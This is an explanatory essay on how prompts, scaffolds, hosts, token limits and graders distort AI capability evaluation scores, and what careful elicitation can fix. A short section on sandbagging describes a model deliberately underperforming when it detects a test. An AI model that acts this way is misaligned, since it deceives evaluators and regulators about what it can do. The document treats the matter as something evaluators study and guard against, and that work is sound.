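# Giving AI models a fair chance in capability evaluations: what careful prompting can repair and what it cannot add

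## What does it mean to give a model a fair chance?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, such as write working code, answer chemistry questions or draft an encyclopedia article. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an evaluation as giving a system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Most of the models tested today are large language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produce text in reply to text. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks in their organisations.

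Anyone testing a model has to word the request, choose the software through which the model receives it, limit how long the model may work, and decide what counts as a good answer. Each of these choices can change the score while the model stays the same. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does after training to bring out what a model can do, including prompts, tools, examples, extra attempts, and sometimes fine-tuning, which is a further, smaller round of training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The institute doesn't tie that range to particular models or tasks, so it is only a rough indication of the size of the effect.

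### The parts of a set-up

The set-up is the prompt, scaffold, tools, sampling settings, access route and grading that an evaluator uses in one evaluation. The prompt is the text that the evaluator sends, including the task and any accompanying material. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the task and applies to the whole exchange, for instance by setting a role or an output format. Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of each next piece of text is. Evaluators run several trials of each task because this randomness means the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next.

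A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, keeps its context (the text it has to work from) and runs it step by step. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold turns a line of that text into a web search or a run of a program, passes the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. As Anthropic points out, anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

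A token budget is the most text that a model may read and write on one task, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The budget matters because many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses up tokens. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it just because the tester allows it to write more reasoning.

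The access route is easier to overlook. Several companies may offer the same model, but they can differ in how much text they let it take in or how coarsely they round its internal numbers to save computing power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that such differences can materially change what the model can do.

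The last part is the grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. A program can check code by running it but can't settle whether an article is good, so evaluators of writing rely on human judges or on a model with a written list of criteria. Grading also includes the rule for combining trials. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its trials and the trials are independent, the chance that all three of three trials succeed is about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. A company that puts the agent in front of customers needs to know the lower figure, while a programmer who can discard bad attempts may care more about the higher one.

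### The score and the gap

A score thus depends on at least three things. Let S(m, c, b) be the average score of model m under set-up c with token budget b. The budget could count as part of the set-up, but it has its own letter because an evaluator can raise it gradually without changing anything else.

People often quote scores as if only m mattered. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without its elicitation conditions, is really a claim about one test configuration. Its audit of the academic literature on language models found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on. Readers of the other articles cannot determine even this basic part of c.

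In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model for an encyclopedia article about a river flood, attaches six sources and ends the message with the required length and style. The evaluation software cuts every message at a fixed number of characters, so the model never receives the last two sources or the closing instructions. Judges give the article 4 out of 10. After the evaluator fixes the cutoff, the same model with the same budget scores 7. The evaluator then writes a paragraph-by-paragraph plan for the article and corrects two factual errors in the draft, and the score rises to 9.

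Was the original score 3 points too low, or 5? That depends on which set-ups the evaluator permits. Let C be a stated set of permitted set-ups. Under-elicitation is then the gap between the best score over C and the score obtained:

U = max { S(m, c′, b) : c′ ∈ C } − S(m, c, b)

The gap for the 4-point run is 3 if C includes only set-ups that deliver the full message and add nothing, but 5 if C also allows the plan and the corrections, even though the model is the same. So the complaint that a test "understated" a model has no definite meaning until someone specifies C.

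Adding set-ups to C can never shrink the gap, so a critic can make any evaluation look unfair by allowing more help, up to a prompt that contains the finished work. If C contains only the set-up already in use, the gap is zero by definition. Grading also has to stay the same across C, or higher scores from generous marking would be mistaken for better elicitation. The International Network likewise says that scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable, but that evaluators may fit prompts and settings to a model when they want to know what it is capable of. In practice, nobody observes the true maximum, only the best score among the set-ups that somebody tried, and part of that score may be luck.

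Researchers can disagree about what belongs in C without using that notation, as they did in a dispute over analogy puzzles. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on several kinds of puzzle, including some that used strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, think the counting problem could explain the drop. The two sides disagree about whether a set-up with a code tool belongs in C, and repeating the test without the tool would not settle that.

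The purpose of the evaluation determines what C should cover. For a judgement about danger, C should cover what an attacker could plausibly do. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, expert knowledge and computing power. For this kind of evaluation, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* requires the testers who play the attackers to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. By that paper's account, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but not everyone who tinkers with openly available models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and to match their methods both to potential misusers and to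 the model's expected use.

Other purposes call for a more modest C. A newspaper that wants to know how a model will serve its reporters should test the prompts and tools they will have. The International Network says that elicitation does not always mean seeking the upper bound of a model's capabilities, and that the evaluator seeks the level relevant to the question. A test gives a model a fair chance when the evaluator has chosen C to fit the question, stated C, and made a reasonable search within it for the set-up in which the model performs best.

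### Three things called sandbagging

Sandbagging means hiding one's strength, and people who work on AI evaluation use the word for three different situations. A model may underperform on purpose, for example because it has detected signs of a test and a low score would serve a goal it has acquired. A developer may tune a model to fail a particular test, as Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only under test conditions. Or an evaluator may handicap the model by accident, as did the evaluator whose software cut off the flood assignment.

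Some researchers reserve the word for deliberate cases because an accident involves no strategy. That usage is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether a failure was deliberate or accidental, and the two need very different remedies. An evaluator who checks what text the model actually received will find the cut-off prompt, but the same check would do little against a model or developer trying to hide what the model can do. The question of a fair chance is about the evaluator's accidents, which careful work can repair.

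Refusals don't fit neatly into any of the three. A model may decline a dangerous-looking task because its developer trained it to, and the grader then records a failure that reveals little about the model's ability. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether such safeguards were on or off, and to justify the choice.

### Too low and too high

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the difference with a student who knows the material but fails the exam from nerves, and another who knows nothing but passes by cheating. A model's score can likewise be too low because the set-up hindered the model, or too high because the evaluator did part of the work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly pairs the mistake of reading human-like abilities into output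 too readily with that of dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a human way.

Millière and Rathkopf contend that people who study language models guard almost exclusively against models that do well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. One of their cases supports this claim. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to match that preparation, the models did as well as the people or better. Those examples hardly seem like unfair help, since the people had received the equivalent.

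The task itself can also hinder a model. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents. A task may require a script without specifying where to save it, while the automatic tests check one particular location. An agent that writes a correct script can therefore fail because it saved the file elsewhere.

Scores can also be too high for ordinary reasons. In the flood example, two of the facts the judges rewarded came from the evaluator. If C excludes that sort of help, the best permitted score is 7 and the 9-point run has a gap of minus 2, so the sign of the gap shows which way the evaluator erred. A less obvious cause is overfitting, which here means adjusting a prompt to the same questions that will produce the final score. The International Network lists failing to separate tuning data from reporting data among the most common and consequential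 mistakes in elicitation. The same evaluation can both hinder a model and give it unearned help, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Whether a score that is too low does more damage than one that is too high depends on the reader. For someone judging danger, a low score is usually worse, because a regulator may clear a model that skilled users can later get to do much more. A score that is too high can lead the same regulator to restrict a harmless model, but the evaluator's help makes a score too high only if real attackers could not supply that help themselves.

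A comparison of models can be wrong even when each error is small, if the errors are unequal. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and confuse another. If a developer spends weeks tuning the set-up for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the ranking will reflect that difference in effort. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, the order of the leading models in mathematical reasoning can change with the sampling settings, the prompt format and even the hardware.

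People deciding whether to use AI for a job often know the least about how it was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinician who reads that language models fail at diagnosis, when the study behind the headline tested one small, older model without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. They object that readers aren't told about these limits, though they do not claim that a better set-up would reverse the result. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit state their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general.

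Buyers also face the opposite risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform. A publisher who bought the article-writing model because of the 9 would get articles that score 7, or would have to pay an editor to write the plans and catch the errors. A publisher who already employs such an editor could fairly rely on the 9 as a score for the editor and the model together.

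## How can an evaluator make a model look worse than it is?

Multiple-choice questions seem to leave an evaluator little room for error, because the text is fixed, the answer is one of four letters, and nobody has to judge style. GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with doctorates in the right field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders scored 34% despite spending over half an hour on each question with web access.

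A good deal of software sits between a multiple-choice question and the score. A template adds instructions, and a programming interface sends the message to the company that runs the model. The model writes a reply within some length limit, a program searches the reply for a letter, and a scoring rule determines how to treat a reply without one. Faults in these steps mostly lower the score, because a lost or unreadable reply can't earn a point, even if the model answered correctly.

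### Asking the question

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compares four public code libraries. Each library puts the same GPQA Diamond questions to a model in a different way.

| Library | Instructions around the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and invites step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 |
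| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with the letter in a set form | Varies with the model, none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Asks only for the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Asks for a last line with the letter in a set form | A one-line "helpful assistant" role | 0.5 |

Temperature is one of the sampling settings. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and higher values make the choice more random.

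To see whether such differences matter, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an openly available reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers), under different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a gap of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of about 2. Repeated runs of a single implementation also varied by about this much. The four templates may still differ, since a real effect of 3 or 4 points would be very hard to detect in a test of this size.

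Other evidence suggests that careful evaluators get similar results on this benchmark. When Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs, the largest gap was 2.8 points and none was statistically significant. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs. But for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published score was 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

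### Getting the question to the model and the answer back

Settings can be lost before they reach the model, just as text was in the flood assignment. Users of gpt-oss can choose among three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the chosen level from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A reader of those results might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss, when the model had never received the instruction to reason more.

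An evaluator can also make a model look worse by using a programming interface that doesn't suit it. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, so an evaluator can use one program to test dozens of models. But this common format may leave out features that a particular model relies on. Anthropic, for example, supports only some of its features that way. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, from using its newer Responses interface instead. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a much larger difference, 23 percentage points, between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer. That figure is a developer's claim about its own product on one benchmark, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than its typical size.

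Epoch AI also measured how much the host affects the score by running five open models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs each. Every model's score varied somewhat with the host. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or truncated replies before the model reached its output limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. A few replies took longer than the ten minutes the evaluation software allowed.

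Low output limits do particular damage to reasoning models. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly. Several hosts allowed less, so Epoch dropped them from that test. A model stopped mid-reasoning has usually not answered yet, so it scores zero on a question it might have gotten right. An article that hits the limit loses its last sections and perhaps its references, and judges may mark it down as thin or poorly sourced. Anyone who opens the file can see that it stops mid-sentence, but nobody can tell this from the average score.

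Bad hosting affects new models most. The hosts in the comparison served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix such faults over time, but independent testers want to publish as soon as a model appears, so the earliest outside scores for an open model should be trusted least. Evaluators can compare these scores with results from the developer's own service, but Epoch AI warns that such services often offer weaker data security guarantees, which discourages evaluators who want to keep their questions private.

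### When an error counts as a wrong answer

In the hosting experiment, Epoch's software retried a failed request up to three times and, if it still failed, scored it as a wrong answer. Epoch chose this rule to expose differences between hosts. For its public results page, Epoch resolves such errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. An evaluator who accidentally leaves the harsher rule in place will mistake the host's failures for gaps in the model's knowledge.

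If errors occur at random, the reported score is (1 − e) × p, where e is the share of questions lost to errors and p is the model's accuracy on the rest. A model that answers 80% correctly will therefore score 72% if one request in ten fails.

Leaving the failed questions out of the calculation restores the 80%, but only if the failures are random. Hard questions tend to draw long replies, which are more likely to hit a time or length limit, so dropping the failed questions may leave an easier test and a score that is too high. If the evaluator can rerun the failed questions under a working set-up, that is better than either dropping them or counting them as wrong.

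Sometimes an evaluator can't get every task to run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the computing environments. Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. Anyone who publishes the 70% figure should state how many problems were missing, because a range of almost 5 points could change the ranking of closely matched models.

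### Answers that the grader cannot read

Even when a reply is complete, a program must find the answer in it, and many programs accept only one format, such as "Answer: C". Under that rule, three older models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI lists Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at 15% and open-mistral-7b at 13%, and attributes these scores to poor formatting.

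The score under such a rule is f × a, where f is the share of replies that the program can read and a is the accuracy among those. If Yi-34B-Chat did no worse than chance on its readable replies, a was at least 25%, so f was at most 60%. In that case, at least 40% of its replies scored zero regardless of their content because the program couldn't read them.

The choice of prompt alone can reduce a model's score to zero. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system that recommends what an organisation should do with a planned change to a product or policy: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The system uses a version of the open model Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for the job. With its usual prompt, it gave the right recommendation in 73% of cases. With a more generic prompt it scored 0%, although the weights, cases and scoring code were the same. The generic prompt had led models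 to write labels such as "delay_release" or "rollback", which the scorer did not recognise.

There were only eleven cases, so 73% means eight correct answers and is a poor estimate of the model's general accuracy. The fall to zero is still informative, because the researchers could see that unrecognised labels caused it. Of the three versions of Qwen3 in this test, the fine-tuned 32B model was most affected by the change of prompt. Khedar and colleagues think fine-tuning had tied its output format to the usual prompt. An evaluator who puts a specialised model into a generic test could easily make the same mistake.

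A model that gives unreadable answers may also lack the skill being tested. In the same project, fine-tuning a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, cut its score from 46% to 6% on a set of 50 cases, and the scorer could not read 35 of the replies. Three of the 15 readable replies were right (20%), the rate expected from guessing among five labels. A more tolerant scorer might mark some of the other replies correct, but the readable ones don't suggest much skill. For this reason, Khedar and colleagues report both the overall score and the accuracy among readable answers.

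Prompts that assign the model a character can also disturb the format of its answers. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) examines prompts that have a model act as if in an altered mental state, and suggests that strong cues of this kind can override the model's training to follow format instructions. An evaluator who adds a colourful role to help the model may therefore cause it to lose points in grading.

Using another language model instead of a fixed rule to grade the answers avoids many of these problems, but it adds another source of variation. In tests such as tau-bench, a second model plays the customer whom the tested agent has to help, and according to Epoch AI, the choice of that model can affect the score considerably.

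### How much does the wording matter?

Many people who have used language models believe that success depends on finding the right words. The research behind this belief began with models that are now old. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words alone and changed only things like capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, meaning the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

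spread = max { A(p) : p ∈ P } − min { A(p) : p ∈ P }

The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 differed by at least two points under one format, another format reversed their order by at least two points about 14% of the time.

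The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so an evaluator who picks one ordinary format will usually miss the best score by less than that. Even so, a median spread of 7.5 points from details like spacing was a serious problem for anyone comparing models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still calls language models' performance highly sensitive to how the prompt is formulated, and its evidence includes the 76-point result and a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

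Some of the sensitivity to prompts reported in earlier studies came from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates. On a science quiz called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Those figures came from comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, without asking it to write an answer. Sclar and colleagues had used a similar method for their main results. When Hua and colleagues let the model write its answer and had another language model compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

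With the new grading, the order of the models also became more consistent across templates. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language-model grader did. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of rigid evaluation. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, though, the new method changes more than the grading. It also has the model write an answer instead of only supplying probabilities, which may account for some of the improvement.

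An average score can also stay stable while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, each asked with all twelve templates. Only 52% of the questions received the same verdict every time. Rewording evidently made some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

### Please, or I order you

Meincke and colleagues, a group centred on the Wharton business school, found a similar pattern when they tested politeness. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times under four prompts. One prompt politely asked for an answer, another ordered the model to give one, a third used the benchmark's standard wording with instructions for formatting the reply, and the fourth dropped those instructions.

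Politeness made little overall difference. Among the comparisons of "please" with "I order", the only significant result was for GPT-4o mini. The share of questions it answered correctly in a majority of attempts was about 7 percentage points higher when the request was polite. On individual questions, however, switching between the two openings could change GPT-4o's success rate by more than 60 percentage points in either direction. Someone who tests both openings on only one question may therefore wrongly conclude that politeness or rudeness generally helps.

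Removing the format instructions had a clearer effect. The share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in at least 51 attempts did not change significantly for either model. Removing the instructions therefore made the models less consistent, but whether it lowers their scores depends on how many attempts must be correct for a question to count.

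These were not reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to models that are. There is more direct evidence for three recent open reasoning models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes a test in which the developers varied the wording, the level of detail in the instructions, the position of the problem and the answer format. They averaged eight runs for each prompt, and the standard deviation of those averages ranged from 0.31 to 1.91 points across four benchmarks in science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developers had an interest in showing that their own model was stable, but two competing models that they tested the same way were also fairly stable.

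Failing to find a difference between prompts is not enough to show that wording makes no practical difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a suitable design for questions from the American law school admission test. Eight models receive the same questions under three prompts, one of which tells the model it is an instructor with a perfect score and gives it a method of reasoning. A statistical test then checks whether any difference between two prompts is within 2 percentage points. With too few questions, this test would fail to establish equivalence, whereas an ordinary significance test can look reassuring because it misses a real difference.

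### Asking a model to think first

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to reason in writing, can have a much larger effect. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They used HELM, a benchmarking framework whose public leaderboards usually give all models the same fixed prompt, and combined it with DSPy, software that assembles prompts from standard parts and can search for better ones.

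The study covered seven benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K test general reasoning, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The other four are medical: MedCalc-Bench asks for calculations from patient notes, Medec for errors in clinical texts, and HeadQA and MedBullets consist of exam questions. The researchers compared five prompting methods:

- HELM's own prompt, which does not ask for reasoning;
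- the same instruction in DSPy's template;
- DSPy's template with a request to reason step by step;
- BFRS, which adds up to three worked examples chosen by random search;
- MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and examples.

Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was as follows.

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy template | With step-by-step reasoning | Best of the DSPy methods |
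|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best method for each model beat HELM's prompt by about 6 points on average. Most of that gain came from asking the models to reason. Averaged over the models, DSPy's template alone raised accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%, step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and the two search methods reached at most 66.3%. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the group, did no better when the prompt asked it to reason, presumably because it already did.

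The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, though both gaps are within the margin of error. The change on GSM8K was larger. GPT-4o scored 81.1% to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 84.0% under HELM's prompt, but 90.7% to 84.2% when each had its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared.

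Results on MedCalc-Bench partly explain why reasoning models depend less on the prompt. Aali and colleagues compared three prompts without instructions to reason with three that had them. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between prompts, and 21.7% with reasoning, with a standard deviation of 1 point. GPT-4o also became more accurate and more consistent. A model that works through a problem in writing may reach the same answer from different prompts, though three prompts per group are weak evidence for a general rule.

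The choice of prompt can also lower a reasoning model's score. On GPQA, o3 Mini scored 57.6% with HELM's prompt and 66.6% with DSPy's template, which did not ask it to reason. Llama 3.3 70B gained 15 points from the same change, while GPT-4o lost about 4. Aali and colleagues do not isolate the cause. One guess is that the template made the answers easier to extract.

Evaluators can't correct other benchmark scores by adding this study's 6-point gain (out of 100). HELM's prompt had no instruction to reason, so the study mostly measures how much that omission lowered scores. Each figure comes from a single run at temperature 0, with replies limited to 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Aali and colleagues also cite earlier research that found chain-of-thought prompting helps most reliably in mathematics and symbolic problems, with more mixed results in long pieces of writing,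 so there is no reason to expect the same gain when a model writes an article.

### Missing information

Strong current models can do badly when the prompt leaves out something they need to know. Khedar and colleagues tested three of them on 50 past decisions about products and policies, using the same five recommendation labels as before. The system's usual prompt named the labels without properly defining them. Adding a paragraph that defined each label and discouraged hedging raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 44% to 68%, and GPT-5.2's from 38% to 66%.

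With the usual prompt, the three models recommended "mitigate" in 33 to 36 of the 50 cases, although it was correct in only 10. With the added paragraph, they recommended it in 16 to 19. The paragraph combined definitions with a warning against hedging, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Another weakness is that the researchers assigned the correct labels themselves, with help from Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, but that would not easily explain why all three models improved so much.

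The difference between rewording a task and leaving out information about it helps explain why research on prompts finds both small and large effects. "Please" and "I order you" convey the same task, and a capable model can recognize that. But even a capable model can't know what an evaluator means by "segment" if the prompt doesn't define it. An evaluator makes the same mistake by asking for "a short encyclopedia article" and having judges mark it against an unstated house style of 800 words with a reference in every paragraph. The model will look worse than it is, and asking more politely won't help.

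### Why weaker models lose more

For smaller models, even the phrasing can still matter. *MemToC* (2026) examines what models do when a tool returns information that conflicts with what they learned in training. Among models trained to follow instructions, the rate at which a model kept its original answer varied by 7 to 15 points across three wordings of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest rate under one wording and the lowest under another. Removing a sentence that said the tool could not be called again made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 9 points less likely to follow the tool when the tool was right.

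Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an explanation from research on children. A test can impose task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months can look towards a named object long before they can say its name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Similarly, turning a sum into a story adds a demand on reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

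Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number-pattern puzzles and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the more demanding test required the model to write the solution, while the other only required it to give the right option a higher probability than the others. For predicting the last word of a passage and recognising grammatical sentences, the researchers either asked the model about the text, which was the more demanding test, or read the relevant probabilities directly.

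Models generally did worse on the more demanding tests, and the drop tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for every ability except the trick questions, so for three of the four. The researchers also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

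Some of the extra loss in the puzzles could come from guessing. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck but will almost never write it by luck, so its scores on the two tests can differ. Guessing can't explain the result on the grammar test, where it scores 50% under either method, but the link with model size there was only just significant (p = 0.046). The models also had no training in following instructions, unlike nearly all the models people use today. Hu and Frank therefore give a plausible explanation of why small models lose more in awkward tests, but not an estimate of how many points a current small model loses.

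A writing test can impose a similar demand by requiring each article as a data file, with every paragraph and reference in its own labelled field. A large model may do this easily, while a small one garbles the labels and gets no credit for decent prose. If the evaluator chose the format only to make grading easier, they should drop it. A publisher whose software accepts only that format has a good reason to keep it, because the publisher couldn't use a model that fails to produce the file.

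## Where does removing an obstacle end and helping begin?

Repairing the cut-off message in the flood assignment raised the article's score from 4 to 7, and the evaluator's plan and corrections raised it from 7 to 9. Few people would object to the repair or credit the model with the corrections. Many other changes are harder to classify. A reminder to check the draft, a list of grading criteria or an outline might remove an obstacle, do part of the model's work for it, or both.

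METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published elicitation guidelines in 2024. Under these guidelines, the evaluator reads the record of each failed run, identifies what went wrong, and considers what it would take to fix it. METR wants the score to reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model and the users of a popular product will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation. For these reasons, METR accepts some repairs, such as extra training, that a newspaper testing a writing assistant probably couldn't carry out.

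### How METR sorts failures

The work begins with basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools properly, then gives it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context. If it is noticeably worse than earlier models at basics such as following a tool's format, the evaluator has more to do. METR then divides the remaining failures into three classes:

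- A spurious failure is unrelated to underlying capability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. METR's examples include software that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits an answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix and may reflect a limit of the model. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example, or struggle to use information from earlier in its context.
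- A tradeoff failure has an easy fix on one kind of task that may do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but an instruction to hurry could spoil tasks that need care.

Failures caused by bugs in the harness are always spurious. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a computer, the harness scrolled up when a Gemini model gave the command to scroll down. A scrolling test failed all six times before the researchers fixed the harness and passed all six times afterwards. They found such bugs by comparing the model's commands with the actions the software carried out. The same comparison can also show that the model is at fault. When a model described a triple-click but issued a double-click command, the researchers counted that as the model's error.

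A model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR considers a habit spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if a language model could learn to spot it too. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard a task is, one standing instruction might fix that. If it overestimates as often as it underestimates, it probably can't judge difficulty. A single failure can't reveal such a pattern. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since chance, ambiguous wording or an unreadable answer could explain it.

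METR treats missing knowledge in a similar way. It counts a failure as real if the model lacks a fact that matters only to one task, but as spurious if the model doesn't know today's date or how its tools work. The same few sentences in every prompt would solve those problems.

The evaluator does most of the repair work on the development set, the tasks reserved for tuning. There the evaluator fixes every spurious failure and makes an honest attempt to reduce real ones through training or a better scaffold. For tradeoff failures, the evaluator can either look for a reasonable fix on the development set or patch them wherever they appear, including on the test set. Tuning can stop once the evaluator has fixed all the spurious failures and addressed every other major type. If new types keep appearing, it can also stop after the evaluator has addressed the five most important causes of failure.

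The rules are stricter on the test set, which supplies the reported score. The evaluator still corrects spurious failures by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing, or counting the run as a success. The evaluator generally counts real failures as failures, and does the same for tradeoff failures it didn't decide in advance to patch. An outside reviewer can then check the records to confirm that every remaining failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted class.

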